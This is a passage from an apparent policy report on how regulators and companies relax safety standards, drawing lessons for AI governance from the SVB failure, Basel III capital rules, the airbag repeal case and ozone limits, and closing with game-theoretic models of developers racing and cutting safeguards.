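Under the old rule, SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets in February 2023. The Yale Program on Financial Stability estimated from public accounts that the bank's liquidity coverage ratio was even lower at the end of 2022, at 75%, according to Finadium. Yet SVB would have passed every month for a year under the reduced version that was due to apply later.

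Critics of the Fed's review make a strong case that the old rules would not have saved SVB. An extra $14 billion could not have covered withdrawals of $140 billion. The old capital rule would have counted less than $2 billion of losses on bonds that SVB might sell, but not the roughly $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. The Fed's main stress scenarios for 2020 to 2022 assumed that interest rates would stay low or fall, so the tests would probably have missed the risk that brought SVB down. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the reviewers' concession that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

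The old rules also might not have applied to SVB in full. Its total assets were too small for the strictest liquidity rule, and it would have been covered only because its foreign exposure exceeded $10 billion. SVB might have kept that exposure lower to avoid the rule.

Under the old rules, SVB's liquidity ratio would have been slightly below the required minimum as early as March 2022 and would have dropped to 73% that September. The bank would have had to publish the ratio every quarter, and managers would probably have had to raise money or change their investments months before customers panicked. It is uncertain whether this would have prevented the run.

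The relaxation also affected how supervisors worked. The Fed raised the asset threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer attention to SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. In 2021, staff dropped a planned action over SVB's information technology because they thought senior policymakers would not support it.

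*Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), by the law firm Davis Polk, disputes this part of the account. It points out that the Fed's independent inspector general was harder on supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture. The inspector general did link the new size categories to weaker supervision, but only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts more blame on inflation and the Fed's interest rate rises.

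Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's head of bank supervision under President Trump, commissioned a new review from an outside firm. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports the review's central finding, that supervisors knew about SVB's main risks at least nine months before the bank failed. Bowman said that none of the 54 formal criticisms supervisors issued from 2019 on dealt with those risks. Her claim seems to depend on a narrow definition, because the 2023 review lists six criticisms of SVB's liquidity planning and one of its interest rate models.

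The new review attributes the delay to complicated rules and unclear authority, while the first emphasised relaxed requirements. Senators objected to the new review in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June, arguing that the first review had already confirmed the effect of the change in supervisory culture. The economist Amit Seru points out that both reviews found that supervisors acted too late. Seru thinks the deeper problem is that supervisors are blamed for intervening wrongly but often escape blame for waiting.

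Easing the rules probably made SVB's failure more likely, because it removed at least one clear warning and made supervisors slower to act. But the failure had several causes, and a single case cannot show that SVB would have survived under the old rules.

### The final Basel III rules

The SVB failure strengthened the case for higher capital requirements, but the US plan to raise them was not adopted. The Basel Committee, in which regulators from the main financial centres agree on common standards, had finished the Basel III rules in 2017. Each country then had to put them into its own law.

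| US plan | Effect on a large bank that now needs $100 billion in capital | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, under Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision | About $120 billion | Formally proposed, then replaced |
| September 2024, also under Barr | About $109 billion for the very largest banks | Announced in a speech but never formally proposed |
| March 2026, under Bowman | About $95 billion | Final rule expected soon |

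Banks fought the 2023 plan unusually hard, including with television advertisements. They argued that it would make loans more expensive and that regulators had not studied its effects properly. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic-language newspaper, they persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Fed to reconsider. The regulators collected more data from banks, and Barr cut the planned increase by about half. The data may have justified part of that cut by showing where the first plan overestimated a risk. But the dispute was still going on when the Trump administration took office, so new regulators could start again.

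The 2026 plan reverses the direction of the reform. It would apply the full new method to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, whereas the 2023 version started at $100 billion (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). A bank the size of SVB would fall well below the new threshold. In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026), Bowman argued for removing overlapping requirements. Large banks currently calculate their capital in two ways, and the plan would replace this with one calculation (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026).

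The package would remove a duplicate calculation, which can simplify a rule without weakening it. But it would also lower capital requirements for banks of all sizes to encourage lending, as OBA's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports. Barr, who is still on the Fed's board, voted against it and warned that it would increase risks to the financial system. Two other governors appointed by Democratic presidents voted to put the plan out for comment but reserved judgment on the final version.

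Some banks asked for even larger cuts. Bowman told Congress in June that the treatment of the largest banks was a compromise, because the industry's preferred method would have reduced capital to levels that made some people uncomfortable. Most bank executives wanted a quick vote with Democratic support, since a future government would find a bipartisan rule harder to reverse. The Turkish magazine Capital reported that Bowman told a House committee on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the rules soon. They would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026).

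Uncertainty about American plans delayed the rules elsewhere. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version by a year, to January 2027, saying it was waiting for those plans to become clearer. It had also considered the effect on British competitiveness. The European Union applied most of Basel III on schedule that month, but it twice postponed the part covering banks' trading activities, from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027. The European Commission said it wanted to keep a level playing field with other financial centres.

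Both authorities delayed because their banks might have to hold more capital than American competitors, and neither claimed that trading had become safer. This makes the delays the clearest cases of economically driven revision in banking. Both authorities acted on the prospect of a weaker American rule, before the United States had adopted one.

### The pandemic exemption

In spring 2020 regulators relaxed another capital requirement, the supplementary leverage ratio. It compares a bank's capital with all of its assets and some other commitments, without adjusting for risk. The rule is hard to manipulate, but it requires as much capital for cash held at the Fed as for a risky loan of the same size.

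This became a problem when frightened companies and investors moved money into banks and the Fed bought huge quantities of government bonds. Suppose a bank has $5 billion in capital and $100 billion in assets, a ratio of exactly 5%, the standard for the largest US banks. If customers deposit another $20 billion and the bank keeps it at the Fed, the ratio drops to about 4.2%, although the bank has taken on almost no new risk. To restore the ratio, it would have to raise capital, turn away deposits, or sell bonds and cut lending during a crisis.

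On 1 April 2020 the Fed let large banking groups exclude US government bonds and deposits at the Fed from their supplementary leverage ratio for one year. It estimated that this would lower their overall capital requirements by about 2%. A related measure let banks within those groups do the same, but those that did needed permission to pay dividends to their parent companies. Regulators wanted the freed capital to support lending and keep the bond market working, not to increase payouts.

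Banks asked for an extension as the deadline approached, and some investors warned that the bond market could suffer without one. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown urged the regulators to refuse. On 19 March 2021 the Fed announced that the exemption would end on 31 March as planned. The bond market continued to function, and no large bank got into difficulty because of the change.

The exemption was unusually well designed. It addressed a specific problem, covered only two kinds of asset and had a fixed end date, so the banks had to argue for keeping it. The S&L board's cuts had no end date, and anyone who wanted to restore the old requirement had to overcome a struggling industry's opposition. Fixed dates are less reliable when the pressure to relax a rule is permanent. The EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules also has end dates, but legislators could postpone them again.

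In November 2025, more than four years after the temporary exemption expired, regulators permanently eased the stricter version of the leverage ratio that applies to the largest US banks. They argued again that it discouraged these banks from trading government bonds. Restoring the old standard for that long was a success for a relaxation of this kind, but the expiry could not prevent a later government with different priorities from easing the standard.

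### Why rules tighten after crises and loosen afterwards

John C. Coffee Jr., a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that oversight follows a "regulatory sine curve", becoming stricter after a crash and then gradually weakening as conditions return to normal.

The costs and benefits of bank regulation fall on different groups. Millions of savers and taxpayers gain from safer banks, but each gains too little to spend much time on capital rules. A few large banks bear most of the cost, so it is worth their while to send lawyers and lobbyists to every meeting. A crisis briefly draws public attention, and politicians can then pass laws that the industry would normally block. Once the public loses interest, the industry can seek exemptions, delays, smaller budgets for regulators and narrower interpretations, and it rarely needs to have the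 law repealed.

The rules for mid-sized banks fit this account well. Congress tightened them two years after the 2008 crisis and loosened them eight years later, during a long period of growth. The next move to loosen them came sooner, three and a half years after SVB failed. In October 2026, Bowman announced plans to raise size thresholds for inflation and economic growth and to reconsider the 2019 categories, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The Fed has also changed its stress tests to make their results less volatile, and expects little effect on total capital. Barr voted against this too, saying it would significantly weaken the tests, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

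The other episodes fit Coffee's theory less neatly. Regulators relaxed the S&L rules during a crisis, when the industry was losing billions, and relaxed the leverage ratio at the start of another crisis. The theory explains why rules weaken when people feel safe. It explains less well why regulators relax a rule when they cannot enforce it without closing half an industry, or when they fear that enforcing it will make a panic worse. After SVB, the tightening phase produced a proposal but no lasting rule, perhaps because the government had protected every depositor and the public had little reason to stay angry.

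The main objection to the theory is that rules written after a crisis can go too far. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that legislators then act in a hurry, know little about what caused the crisis, and adopt proposals already in circulation. Their mistakes can last for decades because laws are hard to repeal. If she is right, some of the later loosening corrects those mistakes, and calling it all decay assumes that the rules were right at their strictest. Romano recommends that crisis laws expire unless legislators renew them after a review.

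This view has support in banking. Barney Frank, who gave his name to the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, came to think its $50 billion threshold was too low. He was not neutral, because he later joined the board of Signature Bank, which benefited from the higher threshold before it failed. Strict capital rules can also move risk instead of reducing it. Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* argues that the post-2008 rules made banks stronger but discouraged ordinary lending, and that less regulated firms took over part of the market. If those firms fail, the damage may spread back to the banks that lend to them.

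Coffee accepts that crisis laws contain errors, but considers a flawed law better than none, since the chance to pass one may not return for many years. Automatic expiry would favour the industry, which is better organised and would only have to block renewal. The episodes above suggest a middle course of keeping the old standard in force until the end of a review that could raise it as well as lower it. The 2018 law instead raised the threshold before the consequences were known.

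### Where the comparison with AI fails

Banking regulators have decades of data on losses from bank failures. FDIC figures show that failed banks cost the insurance fund an average of less than $5 a year for every $100,000 of insured deposits before 1980, and almost $160 between 1980 and 1991. With these data, regulators can estimate how many failures a higher capital requirement would prevent and compare the benefit with the cost to borrowers. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. A developer could drop a safeguard against biological weapons and see no bad result for years, whether or not the safeguard was useful.

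Capital is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Accountants can disagree about the value of a loan, and the S&Ls exploited such disagreements, but regulators can still recalculate a capital ratio. AI safety tests rarely give such a clear result, so it is harder to tell whether an AI standard has become weaker, and by how much.

Banks have permanent supervisors with a legal right to see their records, while outside reviewers of AI developers usually see only what the company agrees to show them. Government supervision would improve access, but it would not guarantee prompt action. About 20 people supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) after it became a large bank. Its supervisors had the information and the authority to act, but they still waited for more evidence while the bank deteriorated.

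Another difference is that banks have deposit insurance, which makes banking safer by preventing many runs and spreading the cost of failures across the industry, but riskier by letting weak banks attract money from savers who have no reason to check on them. AI developers have no such fund, so the victims of a serious accident would depend on lawsuits or government aid. The government could repay the S&Ls' depositors in full several years late, but it could not repay people killed by a biological weapon. This is a reason to be more cautious about relaxing AI standards than the banking record alone would justify.

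The comparison may exaggerate the danger in one respect. The worst savings and loan losses came from owners who had already lost their own capital and were gambling with insured deposits. A profitable AI developer has a valuable business that a disaster could destroy, which gives it a reason to be careful. That reason would be weaker for a developer that was running out of money and needed a successful release to survive.

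## Car restraints and ozone limits: when the law demands evidence for a change

US federal agencies sometimes have to convince a court that they had good reasons for relaxing a rule, which nobody had to do in most of the cases so far. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can overturn an agency's rule, or its repeal of a rule, if the agency has not explained the decision properly. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court used this power against the repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. The law on outdoor air goes further and forbids the regulator to consider cost when it sets limits on pollutants such as ozone. The White House still stopped a stricter ozone limit in 2011, citing regulatory burdens, and a court dismissed the challenge.

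### The restraint rule and its repeal

A 1967 Department of Transportation standard required seat belts in all cars, but too few people wore them. So the department turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. The two types were airbags and automatic belts, which were fixed to the door and moved into place when the occupant got in.

The department changed its mind about these devices several times. In 1976, Secretary of Transportation William Coleman found them technically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist. He had some reason to worry, since Congress had banned rules in 1974 requiring a device that stopped a car from starting until people fastened their belts, which drivers hated. Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, disagreed and in 1977 issued a new mandate covering large cars from model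 year 1982 and all cars by model year 1984. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

In February 1981, a month after President Ronald Reagan took office, the new secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule because of changed economic circumstances and the car industry's difficulties. Two months later, NHTSA delayed the first deadline by a year and proposed repeal. In October, before any manufacturer had to comply, it repealed the requirement.

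NHTSA's official explanation relied mainly on new information about how carmakers would comply. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and occupants could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict a rise in belt use of even 5 percentage points. It did not think such an uncertain benefit justified a cost of about $1 billion. It also feared that an expensive, ineffective rule would turn the public against later safety measures.

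The information was new and relevant, but the manufacturers had created the problem by choosing detachable belts. NHTSA had originally approved only automatic belts that stayed attached. It later accepted detachable ones at a manufacturer's request, after assurances that they would be just as safe. If poor compliance were enough to justify repealing a rule, companies could get a rule repealed by complying with it poorly.

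### What the court required

Insurance companies challenged the repeal. The carmakers' association replied that courts should judge a repeal as leniently as a decision not to make a rule. The Supreme Court disagreed, because an agency that repeals a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment about how best to carry out the law and so has to explain why. The court added that changing circumstances can justify a stricter rule as well as a repeal.

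It also explained how closely judges should look. They should not choose the policy they prefer, but an agency's decision will normally fail if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider
- ignored an important part of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- gave one too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment.

Judges consider only the reasons the agency itself gave for the decision. They cannot supply better ones.

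All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed this test on airbags. The agency had lost confidence in detachable belts, but it still considered airbags effective. The obvious response was to require airbags instead of accepting detachable belts, yet NHTSA's explanation did not discuss that option at all. The industry's lawyers later offered reasons against it, including problems with small cars and likely public opposition, but these could not justify the decision because NHTSA had not relied on them.

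NHTSA had also dismissed automatic belts that could not be detached. It grouped them with devices that force people to wear a belt, and worried that the public would fear being trapped after a crash. But in 1978 it had approved a General Motors belt of this kind, which loosened to let people out, and found that it would cause no serious problem. The court held that NHTSA could change its view but had to explain why.

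The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys of people whose cars already had automatic belts had found much higher use than with ordinary belts.

| Car | Use of ordinary belts | Use of automatic belts |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–1980 | 34% | 84% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–1979 | 34% | 72% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | 31% | 70% |

NHTSA objected that the buyers in these figures were not typical drivers and that their cars had a device that discouraged people from detaching the belts. By the court's account, General Motors had removed its starter lock from the 1980 Chevettes, and use barely fell. The majority accepted that NHTSA was entitled to doubt the surveys, but objected that the agency had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50%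 of motorists already wore belts sometimes, and these people seemed likely to wear an automatic belt more often. According to the appeals court, a rise of 13 percentage points would have been enough to justify the rule's cost.

The majority wrote that uncertainty can be a good reason to repeal a rule, but that an agency cannot simply cite "substantial uncertainty". It has to discuss the evidence it has and normally explain why it is repealing the rule before looking for more. The agency could also consider cost, although Congress had wanted safety to come first. NHTSA had based its judgment that $1 billion was too much on its prediction that the belts would do little good, so it would have to reconsider both the judgment and the prediction.

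### Rehnquist's dissent and the new rule

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, thought NHTSA had adequately explained its decision on detachable belts. The agency had acknowledged that use might rise a little but judged the gain too small to justify the cost. Rehnquist noted that the change seemed related to the election of a president from another party, and called this "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits, within the limits Congress had set.

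There is a good democratic argument for this view. People vote partly on how much regulation they want, and if every change of policy required new facts, the first administration to regulate would bind all later ones. But different priorities can only explain why an administration weighs the same options differently, not why it never considered one of them. Rehnquist agreed with the majority that NHTSA still had to explain why it had rejected airbags and non-detachable belts.

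The court sent the matter back to NHTSA for reconsideration without ordering it to require either device, and allowed the agency to keep the rule suspended in the meantime. The Department of Transportation then adopted a new version that, according to a Justice Department brief, required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986.

The repeal therefore failed in court but still gave the industry several more years before it had to comply. Under the 1977 mandate, every new car would have had passive restraints by model year 1984. NHTSA had estimated in 1980 that they would save 9,000 lives a year once all cars had them. By that estimate, each model year sold without them would lead to roughly 9,000 additional deaths over the cars' lifetime. The true figure may have been much lower because many carmakers planned to use detachable belts.

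### Fox and the reasons for a change of policy

According to Bell's *Fcc v. Fox*, lawyers widely understood State Farm to mean that agencies should base decisions on expertise and facts, not politics. The Supreme Court left more room for politics in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had long tolerated isolated swear words on television. In 2004, after significant pressure from Congress, it decided that even one could be indecent. An appeals court wanted the commission to show why its old reasons no longer held and why the new policy was at least as good.

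The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was asking too much. An agency has to acknowledge that it is changing its policy, stay within the law and give good reasons for the change, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed explanation in some cases, such as when the new policy rests on findings of fact that contradict the agency's earlier findings, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

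Suppose a federal agency requires outside tests of AI models after finding that such tests catch dangerous flaws, and a later administration wants to repeal the requirement. If officials argue that the tests do not work, they must address the earlier finding. If they accept that the tests work but consider them too expensive, they may need to explain less, provided the law lets them weigh cost. The duty to give reasons can therefore make an openly economic argument easier to defend than a doubtful factual one, so it does not favour evidence-driven revisions over economically driven ones.

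The court also distinguished between evidence an agency could easily collect and evidence nobody could get. NHTSA could study how drivers used belts, but no one could deliberately expose children to years of swearing as an experiment. When the evidence can't be obtained, an agency may rely on a sensible prediction. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophes is hard to obtain for similar reasons. An agency could therefore tighten an AI rule without proof that a disaster would otherwise happen, but another agency might relax one based on an equally untested prediction.

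Companies can also use the duty against stricter rules. The Utility Air Regulatory Group (2014) relied on Fox in a Supreme Court petition against a tighter ozone limit, arguing that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to justify departing from its 1997 findings.

### An ozone limit set without regard to cost

Ground-level ozone forms when fumes from vehicles, factories and other sources react in sunlight. It aggravates asthma and heart disease and may contribute to early deaths. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set a limit that is "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA must review the limit every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

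Business groups and three states challenged the limits EPA set in 1997, partly because it had not considered what they would cost. They argued that an expensive limit could itself harm people's health, for example by closing factories and making workers poorer. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the Supreme Court accepted that this could happen. But it ruled that EPA could not consider cost when setting the limits, because Congress had explicitly mentioned cost in many other parts of the Clean Air Act and had left it out of this one. States could still consider cost when choosing how to meet the limits, and other provisions allowed more time in some circumstances.

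Science alone cannot determine the ozone limit. The companies argued that ozone does some harm at any concentration above zero. If so, EPA has to decide how much harm is too much. An official who privately worried about cost could choose a higher limit and describe the choice as a judgment about health. The court noted that proof that EPA had secretly weighed costs would be grounds for overturning a limit, but such proof would be hard to find.

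In 2008 EPA lowered the limit from an effective 84 parts per billion (ppb) to 75, although its scientific panel had unanimously recommended 60 to 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's 2015 Ozone Air Quality Standards* (2017). In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected challenges from those who thought 75 too strict and those who thought it too lax. Winston & Strawn's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Health-Based Ozone NAAQS* (2013) explains that the advisers had not provided an analysis of harmful effects that justified 70, and that scientific uncertainty allowed EPA to depart from their advice. Lazarus (2013) points out that nothing in the ruling suggests the court would have rejected a limit of 70 either. The duty to give reasons may leave a regulator free to choose within the range the evidence supports, or even slightly outside it.

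The ruling was less favourable to EPA on a separate limit meant to protect crops and forests. In *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit sent that limit back because the agency had never determined what level of protection was needed. As in the airbag case, the judges found a step missing from the agency's explanation.

### The White House stops a stricter limit

EPA began to reconsider the 2008 limit under President Barack Obama and sent the White House a draft of 70 ppb in July 2011. On 2 September OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, returned it. OIRA (2011) acknowledged that the law forbade EPA to consider cost and gave three reasons other than cost: a new limit was not yet mandatory and would create uncertainty because the next review was due in 2013, the draft relied on a review of the science as it stood in 2006, and other new rules were already reducing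 ozone. It then cited the president's wish to minimise regulatory costs "particularly in this economically challenging time".

Obama also mentioned regulatory burdens and the economic recovery in *Statement on the Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2011), before explaining that EPA would soon reconsider the limit anyway. Eilperin reported in *Obama pulls back proposed smog standards in victory for business* (2011) that the announcement came shortly after disappointing employment figures. An economic motive seems very likely, since both documents come close to stating one.

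The other reasons proved weak. Legal Planet's *The Ozone Rule* (2011) observed that the letter gave no argument that newer evidence would support a higher limit, and did not dispute that the draft would save many lives. When EPA later reviewed the newer evidence, more than 1,000 studies, its advisers again recommended 60 to 70 ppb. EPA missed the 2013 deadline for that review, environmental groups sued, and a court ordered a decision by 1 October 2015, extending the two-year wait to four.

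Health and environmental groups had also challenged the withdrawal, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case in February 2012, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Lung Association et al. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. Courts normally review only final decisions. The same court applied this principle to car emissions in *California v. EPA* (2019), when it refused to review an announcement that EPA would reconsider existing standards, because the announcement changed nobody's legal duties.

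The five-year deadline did more to end the delay than the ban on considering cost. The ban restricts what EPA may consider when it sets a limit, but it does not make the agency act. A deadline lets outsiders ask a court to order a decision, and the review that follows can lead to a stricter limit. The EU's fixed dates for its high-risk AI rules determine when duties begin, but they do not provide for this kind of review.

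### The limit adopted in 2015

| Decision | Limit | Advisers' recommendation | EPA's estimate of the yearly cost of 70 ppb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, adopted | 75 ppb | 60–70 ppb | $19–25 billion |
| 2011, draft stopped | 70 ppb | 60–70 ppb, from the 2008 review | $19–25 billion |
| 2015, adopted | 70 ppb | 60–70 ppb, preferably below 70 | $1.4 billion outside California |

EPA estimated that a limit of 70 ppb would prevent 320 to 660 early deaths in 2025, again excluding California. The expected cost had fallen sharply because rules already in force for cars, fuel and power plants would bring most areas below 70 ppb on their own. This drop in cost partly supports the decision to wait. Industry had also overestimated how many counties would exceed the new limit, projecting as many as 958, whereas states later listed only 214.

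The scientific committee had warned that 70 ppb would leave little margin of safety. EPA estimated that a limit of 65 ppb would cost $16 billion a year, more than eleven times as much as 70 ppb, and bring health benefits of $15–30 billion, compared with $2.9–5.9 billion at 70 ppb. An executive order requires EPA to calculate such figures, but the administrator may not use them to choose the limit. A senior EPA official told E&E News that the committee had recognised the margin of safety as a policy decision for the administrator. That is a lawful explanation, but outsiders cannot tell whether cost also played a part.

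Adopting the limit did not end the delays. In June 2017 a new EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt, postponed by a year the official list of areas that exceeded it, partly because new officials were reviewing the rule. A House committee had also backed a bill to delay the limit. But EPA did not raise the limit. It kept 70 ppb after another review in 2020, and its *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*, updated in August 2026, lists no later change.

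### How far this protection reaches

A legislature can change a standard without passing any of these tests. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to Congress, so in 1974 Congress could ban rules requiring the starter lock without showing that the lock was ineffective. It could also amend the Clean Air Act to let EPA consider cost.

Careful drafting can also defeat the tests. NHTSA might have won its case with a few more pages on why airbags were unsuitable, using arguments the industry's lawyers had already prepared. An administration with competent staff and enough time can often find a defensible reason for what it wants to do. But the explanation has to fit the agency's own data, and opponents can check it. Officials may give up a plan if they cannot write a convincing explanation for it. The department eventually required passive restraints without a court order to do so, though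 the ruling may not have been the only cause.

Few of the AI standards in the earlier cases have even this much protection.

| AI standard | Who can change it | Whether a court tests the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule of a US federal agency | The agency | Usually, under the Administrative Procedure Act |
| The executive orders of 2023 and 2026 | The president | Not under the Act, which does not cover the president |
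| Export controls, as used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | Mostly not, because export law exempts such decisions from the Act |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Probably not, since it is voluntary |
| State AI laws in California and Colorado | The state legislature | Not for the law itself; state courts can review agencies' rules under it |
| EU AI Act | Parliament and the Council | To a limited extent; EU laws must state reasons, but courts give legislators wide discretion |
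| A developer's safety framework | The developer | No; where the law requires a published justification, no court decides whether it is a good one |

President Trump could therefore revoke the 2023 reporting requirements without discussing what the reports had shown. If Congress had told an agency to write those requirements as a binding rule, the agency would have had to explain the repeal and respond to objections.

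Anyone can apply the justices' test from the airbag case to a company's policy, even if no judge can enforce the result. By that standard, Anthropic's inconclusive tests did not justify dropping its promise to pause, just as the faults of detachable belts did not justify abandoning airbags. The company needed its other arguments, chiefly the one about competitors, to defend the change.

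## Does competition lower safety standards?

Competition lowers safety standards most reliably when a developer gains customers or time by dropping a safeguard while other people bear most of the harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite their rivals' conduct in their safety frameworks as a possible reason to do less. But researchers who studied competition between states and countries found few real races to the bottom, and in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without waiting for their rivals. Several proposals would slow the whole industry together, though US antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to.

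### Why each developer gains by cutting safeguards

The figures in this example are invented. Two developers split a market worth 100, and full safeguards cost each 5. A developer that cuts its safeguards while its rival keeps them can release models sooner, so it takes 60 of the 100. Each developer that cuts safeguards also adds an expected loss of 10 to both, because an accident would bring lawsuits and turn customers against the whole industry. The table shows what one developer earns.

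| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival cuts its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its safeguards | 50 − 5 = 45 | 40 − 5 − 10 = 25 |
| Developer cuts its safeguards | 60 − 10 = 50 | 50 − 10 − 10 = 30 |

Cutting safeguards earns the developer 5 more whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut and earn 30 each, instead of the 45 each they would have earned if both had kept them. This is a collective action problem because each developer gains by dropping a standard alone, even though all would gain if all held to it.

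A penalty of 6 for cutting safeguards reverses the result. A developer that cuts them alone then earns 44, compared with 45 if it keeps them. If its rival has already cut safeguards, it earns 24 by cutting them too and 25 by keeping them.

New evidence can also make keeping safeguards the better choice, without any penalty. If the developers learn that each cut adds an expected loss of 16 to both, a developer that cuts alone earns 60 − 16 = 44, again less than the 45 it earns when both keep their safeguards. If its rival has cut, it earns 50 − 32 = 18 by cutting too and 40 − 5 − 16 = 19 by keeping its safeguards.

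A developer that cuts the safeguard gains 15, 10 from its rival's customers and 5 from lower costs, so it will cut whenever its own expected loss is below 15. Taken together, the two developers gain nothing from customers moving between them. Each cut saves them 5 and costs them twice one developer's expected loss, so a single owner of both companies would cut only if that loss were below 2.5. Competition therefore changes the outcome only when the expected loss is between 2.5 and 15. Below that range even a monopolist would drop the safeguard, and above it each developer would keep it out of self-interest.

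None of these figures includes harm to the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on people outside the company and its customers. Even a developer with no rivals could therefore spend too little on safety.

### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

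A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that figure is higher. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for the same values:

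| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win against many competitors.

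If everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only the precautions its lead allows. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while one that is at least 1 ahead takes full precautions. Similarly, Anthropic's policy commits the company to delaying dangerous models while it has a significant lead.

Each team in this model chooses only once, so it can't respond to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's advances.

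The outcome depends on the rate of disaster the firms would face in a race. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this rate in one number, the effective hazard. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| What the firms can sustain | Effective hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, but no lasting restraint | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 |
| Either racing or restraint | Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 |
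| Restraint, but no unconditional race | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 |

Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing to holding back together. Between the cutoffs, both would be better off if they both held back, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above the upper cutoff, racing is so dangerous that a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival did not.

In the middle range, a firm that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. Each can enforce the arrangement by threatening to race forever if the other breaks it. In the example with two developers, by contrast, each did better by cutting safety whatever the other did, so a promise from the rival would have changed nothing.

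That threat works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. AI developers use models internally before releasing them, and a long delay before release lets a cheating firm build a lead before its rival can react. In the middle range, restraint therefore breaks down if the delay is too long. Information has the opposite effect from the one in the 2013 model, because firms can now use it to enforce restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which firms facing high risk would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they cannot monitor each other well, each may keep going in the hope that the other will give up first.

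### How much one company can achieve alone

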